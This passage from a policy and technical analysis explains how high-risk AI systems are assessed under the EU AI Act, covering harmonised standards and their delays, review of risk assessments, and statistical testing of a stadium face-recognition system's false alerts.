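The presumption also covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an annex, called Annex Z (or ZA), that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the Commission requires the drafters to list there any relevant requirements that the standard misses. A company that follows a standard on logging perfectly may still get no presumption that its system meets the accuracy requirements. The presumption is also not evidence that the standard works, because it rests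 on the Commission's review of the text, and nobody has to show that systems built to the standard make fewer mistakes.

Standards remain voluntary. The software company may use another method, but it then has to persuade the notified body that the method is adequate.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission has cited one standard for the high-risk rules, EN 18286 on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

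CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* confirms that EN 18286 is meant to support Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Article 17 is not one of the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission also asked for the standards, and this one in particular, to cover the technical documentation under Article 11, and the October 2025 draft has a clause on product documentation. How far the final version counts for Article 11 depends on its Annex ZA.

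In its 2025 request, the European Commission summarised the Act as attaching the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, so it is unclear how much formal weight the citation gives EN 18286. In practice, a notified body would still need a very good reason to reject procedures that follow a standard the Commission has just approved.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the draft's contents list, which includes clauses on verification and validation, data management, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the legal requirements that apply to providers. Such a standard helps an auditor judge the software company's procedures, but it does not set a limit on false alerts.

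The remaining standards are drafts, marked "prEN". The stages below come from several catalogues, and the overview comes from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published in July by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government portal for standards. It lists even drafts that have reached the enquiry stage as "under development", so some drafts in the lower rows may have moved further.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
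|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
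| Data sets | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

The risk management standard is still a draft. The Lithuanian standards body's project page, *DI rizikos valdymas* (Lietuvos akreditacijos ir standartizacijos agentūra, 2026), lists a comment period from 15 May to 14 July and submission to a formal vote as a later stage. DIN, the German standards body, opened its comment period only in September. The May draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was also a text for comment.

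The draft logging standard reached the enquiry stage about 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard in early September 2027, three months before the rules for the listed uses apply.

The drafts further behind have no time to spare. EN 18286 took roughly a year to go from enquiry draft to citation, so a draft that enters enquiry now would be ready just as the rules begin. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, before the forecast date for the logging standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend it. The software company can do without a notified body only once it has the full set of standards, and it would be unwise to count on that.

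As a fallback, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In the meantime, it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers work out what the Commission expects, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

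### Standards for the assessment itself

Two of the documents in progress concern how to assess an AI system, but they probably won't settle the questions left open in the first table.

The first is prEN 18285. According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, it will specify procedures for assessment under the AI Act, both by internal control and with a notified body, and is intended for providers of high-risk systems. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes the same project as mainly for people who develop and run assessment schemes and who test and certify AI systems. A change of audience would matter because a standard for providers can set out which documents the software company should prepare and the order of its checks, but it does much less to ensure that two notified bodies test the system in the same way. Neither summary mentions sample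 sizes or acceptance criteria.

ISO/IEC DIS 42007, the later draft of the international guide to assessment schemes, would give scheme writers a common structure and vocabulary. But ISO describes it as a high-level framework, so each scheme writer would still have to choose the properties, the tests and the limits. Two schemes that follow the guide could therefore pass different systems. Following it also brings no presumption of conformity in the EU, because it is not a harmonised standard.

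There is not even a standard for describing what is being assessed. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741* concerns a framework for such descriptions, but it is still a proposal.

### Methods without thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai, of Sapienza University of Rome, argue that the limits are missing because a general AI standard can specify methods and evidence but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector.

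They observe that AI is usually a component of a larger system. The danger posed by a model that predicts equipment failures, for example, depends on how operators read the prediction, whether they have learned to ignore it after false alarms, and how maintenance schedules change in response. How much error is tolerable therefore depends on the surrounding system and its sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

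They propose two layers of standards. General standards would define families of tests, the form of the evidence and the records to keep. Sector standards would add operating conditions and limits to the same tests. For example, for a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first, a clinical standard could set the minimum share of serious cases the system must detect and require its confidence estimates to be reliable for each demographic group. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits.

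For the general layer, Bisconti and Galisai want standards to treat a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable, even when individual outputs differ, because many AI systems give varying outputs. A laboratory would fix the software version and other settings for a first measurement, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the result changes, with confidence intervals. For the stadium, the laboratory could measure the false alert rate in good light, then again in dim light, with people wearing scarves and with older photographs. Two laboratories that followed this protocol should get similar figures, even if they disagreed about whether the figures were good enough.

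According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what levels are acceptable.

The argument seems right about what a general standard can do. Its weak point is the second layer, which somebody has to write. Medicine and rail transport have long-established safety rules and bodies that could add AI limits to them. It is much less clear who would do this for exam grading, hiring or stadium security. The Commission's request allows sector specifications but does not require them. It singles out biometrics as an area where standards may cover specific uses, so the stadium system has better prospects than most. The request also refers to special requirements for sector specifications on human oversight, but its section on that subject contains none.

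If nobody writes the sector standard, the software company sets the limit, and the presumption of conformity may then protect the method it used. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require a gradual release with close monitoring where nobody knows the right threshold. The stadium company might start with one camera and stop if false alerts became too frequent, which is sensible but still requires someone to decide how many are too many.

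### Who should make the value judgements

Setting a limit on false alerts partly means deciding how many innocent visitors a steward may stop to catch one person on the list. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they cannot determine from their expertise which balance is fair.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about who makes such decisions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards, and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes published.

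The European Commission replied that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a survey of JTC 21, begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint was partly about consultants not disclosing their clients. The Commission has no official statistics to check the survey against, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also would not show who does most of the writing.

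Small-business, trade union and consumer organisations also lead or take part in the committee's groups, which is evidence against the view that big technology companies run it. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC, ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection. The EU funds part of this participation. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average, which covers its standards work on all subjects, including AI.

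The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The Commission accepts that the public has a right to see a standard once it is cited, because it then forms part of EU law. It does not accept this for drafts and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect yet and that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The experts' code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who said what without consent. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the text already contains the main choices, and outsiders cannot read the minutes that record the reasons for them. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the issue on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

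Keeping thresholds out of the general standards answers part of the criticism, because the committee then does not decide how many innocent people a steward may stop. But the decision moves to the provider, which has a direct interest in the answer and whose internal discussions are even less public. A limit published by a mixed committee would be easier to challenge than one the provider sets privately. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 describes how a provider can consult affected people about their fundamental rights, but only in an "informative" annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement.

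In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC decided to let the AI standards skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, and to have a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts. The obvious objection is that the text changes after the enquiry, so without a second vote the national bodies never approve the published version. A smaller drafting group also makes it easier for a few well-funded participants to prevail. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the decision as "exceptional and temporary" and said that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication.

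The first standard, EN 18286, apparently did not skip the formal approval vote, since iTeh Standards records that one closed on 11 June 2026. For the others, skipping the vote is probably tolerable where the content is mainly technical, such as the format of a log. It is harder to justify for the standards on bias and human oversight, where people disagree about what is fair as well as what works. Those are also among the drafts with the least time left.

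## Checking the risk assessment

In the risk assessment, a provider works out what could go wrong with its system and what to do about it. A hazard missing from the assessment will probably be missing from the tests too. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to do this assessment but does not specify how an assessor should check it.

The closest thing to a method is the draft standard prEN 18228. The full text costs at least €173.40 from DIN, but the contents list, scope and definitions are free to read. They describe a process that continues throughout the system's life. Management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider turns that policy into criteria. The provider then describes the system's purpose and likely misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and tests the result. Finally, it evaluates the remaining risk, both for each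 hazard and for the system as a whole, and keeps collecting information after sale. The records form the risk management file.

CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft mainly for providers, but assessors can follow much the same order. Until the standard is finished, they can instead use *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which breaks Article 9 into verification activities and matches them with existing international standards.

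### Purpose and misuse

The assessor starts by establishing what the system is for. The Act's definition of intended purpose, which the draft repeats, covers sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation, so the assessor should read all of these. Suppose the stadium system's instructions describe it as an aid to a human operator, but the sales brochure says it will keep banned fans out automatically. The software company then has to assess the risks of automatic refusal or change the brochure.

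Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. According to a note in the draft, part of which iTeh Standards reproduces, misuse can be intentional or unintentional. An operator might lower the threshold after missing a banned person, or send a steward without comparing the pictures because alerts are piling up. The stadium company might add ticket touts to the list, although nobody has banned them. A risk file is inadequate if it covers only use that follows the instructions, however thorough it is otherwise.

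### Two lists of hazards

The assessor should write its own list of hazards before reading the provider's, because it is hard to think of new hazards after reading someone else's list. In the draft, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a false match between a visitor and a banned person. A hazardous situation arises when somebody is exposed to the hazard, for example when an alert appears in the control room. The harm occurs when a steward turns the visitor away. Separating these stages helps the assessor see where somebody could still intervene.

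Annex A of the draft gives examples of hazards, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) looks for sources of risk in the Act's requirements. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that providers generally know about risks to privacy, data protection and equal treatment, but that many do not consider wider effects on rights. The study used 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. These interviews can show what providers overlook, but not how often.

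In the stadium, the wider effects could include a visitor being turned away with nobody to appeal to, or people no longer attending because they do not want a camera to scan them. Children need separate attention because the draft treats everyone under 18 as part of a vulnerable group, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to affect them badly.

The assessor then compares the two lists. If a hazard appears only on the assessor's list, the provider may have considered and rejected it, in which case it should be able to explain why. The hazard may also fall outside Article 9, which covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The stadium company decides whom to ban, so the software company's file does not have to cover whether a ban is fair. The file should cover the risk that an expired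 ban stays on the ban list, because that depends partly on the software.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both sides missed. Software engineers have borrowed a method for this from biologists who estimate animal populations. Suppose the provider lists 20 hazards and the assessor 15, with 12 on both lists. The assessor found 12 of the provider's 20, or 60%. If the assessor's 15 hazards are also 60% of all hazards, there are about 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so both sides missed about two. The estimate will be too low if both sides worked from the same template, because they will tend to miss the same hazards.

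### From the hazard to the test result

An assessor rarely has time to trace every hazard through the file. It can choose the most severe ones, some whose control depends on the customer's staff, and one or two at random so that the provider cannot predict the selection. For each, it looks for the control in the product, the test of that control, and the software version tested.

Article 9 requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate, and finally to give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a software change that would have solved the problem.

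For the stadium, part of the assessor's notes might look like this:

| Hazard | Control | Evidence in the file | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false match leads a steward to refuse a visitor entry to the stands | An operator compares the two pictures first | In a trial, operators rejected 57 of 60 false alerts | The operators had unlimited time |
| The system makes more errors for some groups than for others | The company added training photographs of under-represented groups | A test report gives error rates by sex and age | The report gives no rates by skin colour |
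| The list is outdated and still includes people whose bans have ended | The software deletes each entry on its expiry date | In a test, the software deleted all 20 expired entries | The date is optional, so an entry without one never expires |

The operators in the trial wrongly accepted three of the 60 false alerts, or 5%. At that rate, stewards would stop about six innocent visitors per match, given the 120 false alerts calculated earlier. Match days are also harder than the trial. If the crowd arrives within 90 minutes, a false alert appears every 45 seconds on average.

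Article 14 already requires a second person to confirm each match. If the second operator made mistakes independently of the first, wrongful stops would fall from six per match to 0.3. That estimate is optimistic, since both operators would be looking at the same blurred picture.

The missing expiry date is the easiest gap to fix, but testing the model's accuracy would never reveal it. To find it, the assessor has to read the design or try to save an entry without a date.

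### How harm to rights differs from injury

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A toaster manufacturer can count burns and grade their medical severity. The draft extends the older product-safety definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, which does not have to cause any damage. For example, looking at someone's private data without consent interferes with their privacy even if they never find out.

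By this definition, the stadium system probably interferes with the privacy of all 40,000 visitors at every match, so there is no point in rating the likelihood of interference. The important questions are how serious the interference is and whether the law permits it. Privacy is a qualified right, so the law allows interference under certain conditions. The law allows no interference with absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, so there is no acceptable level for a provider to calculate.

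Likelihood does matter for wrongful stops, but the figure depends on the unit the provider uses, such as a single comparison or a whole match. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) makes this point with online platforms, where a single post rarely does harm but a year of posts may. In the stadium, the chance of a false alert is 0.001% per comparison. The software compares each visitor with 300 people, so the chance is about 0.3% per visitor at each match. A season-ticket holder who attends 20 matches has roughly a 6% chance of at least one false alert, and it is practically certain that somebody will trigger one at any given match.

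All these figures describe the same system, and a provider can choose the one that looks best. Even the 6% is misleading if errors are not random, because a man who resembles someone on the list may trigger an alert at almost every match, while most people never do.

Gasiola and colleagues call the exploitation of such choices "risk hacking". A provider could also collect very little data, observe no wrongful stops and estimate their probability as zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which adds little work for the assessor and makes it easier to spot a choice that makes the risk look low.

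Severity is harder still to express as a number, and the draft does not require one. Courts sometimes put a price on a violation, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data, but there is no sensible price for damage to freedom of expression or democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights. An assessor could then check whether the software company ranked being led away in front of other fans above a one-minute delay and, if it did not, ask why.

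The usual way to combine the two ratings is to multiply them, but this can rank trivial harms above grave ones. On a scale where a minor delay has a severity of 1 and a grave violation 1,000, a delay with a probability of 20% scores 0.2, while a grave violation with a probability of one in 10,000 scores only 0.1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which severity comes before probability. Their evidence comes mainly from how the Act prohibits and classifies systems, so it applies to a provider's risk file only by analogy. The approach still seems preferable for risks to rights, because a provider can easily manipulate the probabilities.

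*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) keeps both ratings but adds a balancing test afterwards to decide whether the use is suitable at all. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide from two organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which affected people or their representatives help judge severity and likelihood. The guide concerns assessments before a system goes into use, but an assessor could reasonably ask whether the software company spoke to any supporters' clubs. Under the draft, the views of affected people can count but do not decide whether an interference occurred, because someone under covert surveillance does not know about it and so has no view of it.

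### Judging what remains

Once the controls are in place, the assessor has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft leaves the acceptable level to the provider. iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* describes the same arrangement in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. But a device manufacturer can compare its product with existing treatments, whereas wrongful stops at a stadium have no obvious benchmark.

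The Act's wording does not help much either, because technical feasibility does not determine how high the threshold should be. The software company could nearly always reduce wrongful stops further by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more of the banned people, so somebody has to decide how far to raise it.

The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society, and a software company has no special knowledge of those values. The assessor can at least check when the company set its criteria, what evidence it used and whom it consulted. Suppose a system causes six wrongful stops per match. It fails if the criterion is two. If the criterion is ten, it passes, but the assessor still has to decide whether ten is defensible. The company will find ten hard to justify if it chose that number after seeing the test results.

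The risks also need to be evaluated together, because several individually acceptable risks can fall on the same people. If the model makes more false matches among elderly visitors, and operators also find it harder to compare old faces with old photographs, elderly visitors bear both risks. This may be hard to see if the file lists the risks separately.

### Catalogues, protocols and assurance cases

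Several methods give such a review a fixed structure. They produce different things, and none removes the need for judgement.

| Method | What it produces | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue | A completed questionnaire, with evidence and arguments for each criterion | How much protection the use requires, and when the evidence is sufficient |
| capAI | An internal review protocol, a summary datasheet and a scorecard for outsiders | Which values the organisation adopts, and whether each stage of development respects them |
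| Assurance case | A written argument that links each safety claim to evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and which objections are missing |

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes the Fraunhofer catalogue, which comes from a German research organisation and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first determines how much is at stake in each dimension, then works through detailed questions about the system.

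Luciano Floridi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published capAI in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. It covers a system's life from design to retirement. Its internal protocol stays with the company, its datasheet contains information for the EU's public database of high-risk systems, and its scorecard summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and the public. capAI is mainly for providers that assess themselves, so an independent assessor would have to ask for the internal protocol, which contains most of the useful detail.

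An assurance case starts with a main claim, such as that stewards will rarely stop innocent visitors. This is supported by smaller claims, for example that false alerts are rare and that operators reject most of them, and those are supported by evidence. The assessor looks for weaknesses in each link. If operators had no time limit in a trial, the trial does not show that they will reject false alerts on a busy match day. Because the assurance case sets out the links in a diagram or text, it is easy to see which claim then loses its support.

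An assurance case is probably the most useful of the three formats for an independent assessor, because the provider has to explain why it considers its evidence sufficient. A catalogue is better for finding subjects that the provider forgot. A good writer can also make a weak argument look strong in an assurance case, and good writing is becoming easier to produce. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) already uses AI to produce such cases for another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

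### The emotion recognition study

In January 2026, Autischer and colleagues reported using the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess a system, improve it and assess it again. The system came from an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and an interactive film changes its plot to suit the viewer's emotion. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it. The model classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

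The rebuilt model was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The existing documentation concentrated on accuracy, but testing showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have with no preference among the four emotions. The training pictures also had no information on race, age or gender. The researchers estimated these with another AI tool and found that the pictures were skewed towards white and middle-aged people.

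They then built a larger model, added pictures, labelled them by demographic group, and simulated bad light and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They ran out of time to assess the other four dimensions, some of which also carried a medium risk.

The result depends heavily on what the researchers were willing to accept. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. They accepted this because they could not find more training pictures and the installation was not mainly for elderly people, though they say other uses would require a solution before certification. They also accepted a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups without giving a limit for it. The new model's higher confidence is not clearly an improvement. If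 the 79% confidence figure covers all the test pictures, the model is overconfident, since it is right only 68% of the time.

Autischer and colleagues state that passing the catalogue does not amount to legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so completing it brings no presumption of conformity. The provider would still need a quality management system, complete technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the formal assessment procedure. Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so the provider cannot self-certify and will need a notified body until a full set of standards exists. The researchers recommend the catalogue as preparation, and their improvements to the model support that recommendation.

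### Turning legal duties into questions

The Fraunhofer catalogue predates the final Act. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) start from the Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to write questions for recruitment software that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist for a human recruiter.

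The checklist divides Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, and the list of required documentation in Annex IV, into 94 items. Each item has between one and 22 questions, 488 in total. For example, the duty to keep the remaining risk acceptable becomes questions about which hazards exist, how the provider defines and measures acceptable risk, and why it accepts the risk that remains from each hazard. Developers answer with evidence. To show the risks of scoring applicants, they might compare scores across demographic or language groups, or submit a range of simulated applicant profiles and look for bias.

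An assessor could put most of the Article 9 questions to the stadium's software company almost unchanged. The questions make it harder to skip a subject, but they include no criteria for a passing answer. The provider is supposed to satisfy all 94 items, but someone still has to decide whether an answer such as "we consider this risk acceptable because it is rare" is good enough.

A provider that builds on a closed language model may also be unable to answer some questions, because the model's developer has to give it only fairly general information. The fuller documentation is reserved for the AI Office and national authorities. The recruitment company is still legally responsible for the finished system. Punzi and colleagues suggest contracts that oblige the model's developer to share what is needed, though a small recruitment company may have little power to demand such a contract.

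The questions have not yet been tested with users, and no job applicants helped write them. The study therefore shows that the Act can be broken down into specific requests for evidence, but not that doing so leads to fairer hiring.

### Does this reward good paperwork?

A company with skilled writers can produce an excellent file for a bad system, and a small company with a safe system may fail because its file is poor. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) similarly criticises management frameworks for governing whether risk management takes place rather than what tests of the system reveal. Riehle, summarising the FRA report for the legal journal eucrim, notes that self-assessments are often insufficient because providers lack knowledge and may do only the minimum. The emotion recognition study also supports this concern, since the researchers found the low confidence only when they tested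 the model.

Tests also have blind spots. A laboratory that measures only accuracy will not discover that the expiry date is optional or that a rejected visitor has nobody to complain to. It also cannot choose realistic test conditions without knowing how the customer will use the system. In the emotion recognition study, the catalogue's questions about fairness revealed that demographic data were missing, which the researchers needed to test for unequal error rates. A file also commits the provider to specific claims, which an assessor can check and an authority can later use against the provider.

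This reply works only if the assessor checks some of the file's claims against the product. A notified body can do that for the stadium system, because it can demand further tests or run them itself. The reply is much weaker for the recruitment software, because under internal control the company that writes the answers also decides whether they are good enough.

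## Testing accuracy, robustness and bias

Suppose the software company improves its model and states in the instructions that the stadium system raises fewer than one false alert per 1,000 searches of people not on the ban list. With 40,000 visitors, that would mean fewer than 40 false alerts per match, compared with the 120 assumed so far. The company's risk assessment depends on this figure, because fewer false alerts mean stewards stop fewer innocent people. The notified body can require a test of the claim or run one itself.

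### Turning the claim into a test

The assessor first has to define what counts as a search and what counts as a false alert. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition, and *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how NIST counts errors. The tester searches for people who have no photograph on the list, counts the searches that return anybody at or above the threshold, and divides by the total number of searches. A search that wrongly returns three banned people counts as one error.

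In video, what counts as a search is less clear. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, a visitor who takes four seconds to walk past it appears in 40 pictures. If the company counts every picture as a search, one false alert per 1,000 searches could mean up to one false alert for every 25 visitors, or 1,600 per match. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general standard for testing biometric systems, counts by transaction, which can include several pictures of the same person. The assessor should therefore treat each visitor's walk past a camera as one search.

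The acceptance criterion also needs a limit on misses, because a system that never raised an alert would produce no false alerts but would be useless. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so the assessor has to measure both at the same setting, and a pass at a threshold of 0.80 does not show that the system would pass at 0.65.

NIST also warns that similarity scores are not probabilities and that the meaning of a threshold often changes from one version of an algorithm to the next. A monthly update could therefore triple the false alert rate even if the control room keeps its threshold at 0.80.

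### How many people the test needs

If a system's false alert rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alerts in *n* independent searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. An assessor who sees no false alerts in *n* searches can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, call this the Rule of 3. To support a claim of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 searches, the assessor needs about 3,000 searches with no false alerts.

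Such a test can easily reject good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000, half the declared limit, still has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alert in 3,000 searches. A larger test can allow a few errors and give the same protection against bad systems.

| False alerts allowed | Searches needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
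| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,600 | 56% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it runs 3,000 searches, sees one false alert, then runs 1,800 more searches and passes the system because they produce no false alerts. This policy raises the chance of passing a system with a true rate of one false alert per 1,000 searches from 5% to more than 7%.

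An overall result can also hide a problem in one group. Eight false alerts in 18,000 searches would support the company's claim, but if all eight occur in one of six equally large groups, that group's false alert rate is 2.7 per 1,000. To support the claim for each group separately, the assessor needs at least 3,000 searches per group, or 18,000 in total, and a test of that size allows no false alerts. A system with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000 in every group would pass this test about once in 8,000 attempts. With 17,000 searches per group and up to ten false alerts allowed in each, the same system would pass about one time in five, but the test would take 102,000 searches.

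Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, so a laboratory may prefer to film 300 volunteers ten times each. The resulting 3,000 searches are not independent, because the same few lookalikes may trigger a false alert every time. Survey statisticians correct roughly for this with a formula. With *m* pictures per person and a correlation *ρ* between results for the same person, *n* searches provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

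| Correlation between results for the same person | Independent searches that 3,000 are worth | 95% upper limit if there are no false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 1.9 per 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 5.5 per 1,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 10 per 1,000 |

A laboratory cannot estimate the correlation from a test without false alerts, so the cautious choice is to count people instead of pictures. Mansfield and Wayman recommend recruiting as many people as practicable and only then taking more pictures of each, preferably on different days. Laboratories are tempted to recruit fewer people and take more pictures of each because this produces more attempts for the same effort. In Mansfield and Wayman's example, the effort needed to collect 240 attempts from 240 volunteers could produce 1,200 attempts from 200 volunteers.

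Where errors do occur, the laboratory can use the bootstrap, a method listed in the contents of a draft of the biometric standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2019). For the stadium, a computer would repeatedly draw a random set of volunteers, keep all the pictures of each, and recalculate the error rate. The spread of these rates shows how uncertain the original figure is.

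Misses are usually common enough to count directly. Mansfield and Wayman's Rule of 30 requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If the stadium system misses about 5% of banned people, the laboratory would need 600 volunteers to observe 30 misses, and could split them between two test lists of 300.

iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes an ISO/IEC standard for estimating rare false matches from a small sample. The laboratory fits a statistical model to the highest scores of people who are not on the list. If the highest score in 1,000 searches is 0.62, for example, the model estimates how rarely a score would reach 0.80. This works only if the highest scores follow a regular pattern, and relatives can break it. A banned man's identical twin,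 for example, may score far above everyone else. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, according to *Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by NIST's Patrick Grother.

### Finding data the provider has not used

A model can do well on photographs from its training data without being good at recognising new faces. Annex VII gives the notified body access to the training data, so it can check whether anyone in its test set also appears there and remove them from the test. It should also keep its test footage secret, or the company could tune the next version to it.

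In 2002, Mansfield and Wayman did not accept artificial images, such as generated faces, as good practice. They argued that such images probably favour systems that model faces in the same way as the image generator. Generators have improved greatly since then, but this objection still seems valid.

The labels in the test data also need checking. Mansfield and Wayman warn that data collection errors can easily outnumber the biometric device's own errors. In a test that allows no false alerts, one volunteer recorded under the wrong name can turn a pass into a fail.

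ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of test, which would look roughly like this for the stadium system:

| Kind of test | What the assessor would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology evaluation | Run the model on stored footage | It leaves out the stadium's own cameras and crowds |
| Scenario evaluation | Send volunteers through a mock concourse | Volunteers may behave differently from fans who are late for kick-off |
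| Operational evaluation | Use the installed system on a match day | Nobody knows how many banned people walked past, so the assessor cannot count misses |

The assessor can partly solve the last problem by putting volunteers on the list and sending them into the crowd. This requires the stadium company's consent, and filming real visitors for a test also raises data-protection questions. A sensible approach is to run the large-scale test on stored footage first, then a smaller test on a match day to check that the footage was realistic.

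### What NIST's results can tell an assessor

Developers submit algorithms to NIST for free, and NIST runs them on photographs it does not release. Grother notes that the results are not a certification. They are still useful for judging whether a provider's claim is plausible.

The stadium claim is plausible. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a rate of one false alert per 1,000 searches. Less prominent developers also do well. Biometric Update reported that an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th at best in a test of more than 350 algorithms. It failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million comparisons. With 300 people on the list, that rate would give about 0.3 false alerts per 1,000 searches, provided the algorithm compares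 each face separately with each photograph on the list. Some search algorithms do not, which is why NIST tests searches separately.

Before relying on a NIST result, the assessor should confirm that the company sells the version it submitted and check which table the figure comes from. One set of NIST results covers police investigations, in which the system always returns the most similar faces and a human examines them. These searches use no threshold, so every search for a person who is not on the list produces false candidates. A company could quote an excellent hit rate from that table, but the figure would be irrelevant to live alerts in a stadium.

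The type of image also matters. NIST tests group differences using portraits of the kind people submit for visas and pictures from border crossings. It also tests searches that use video of people who are not posing for the camera, which is closer to conditions in the stadium.

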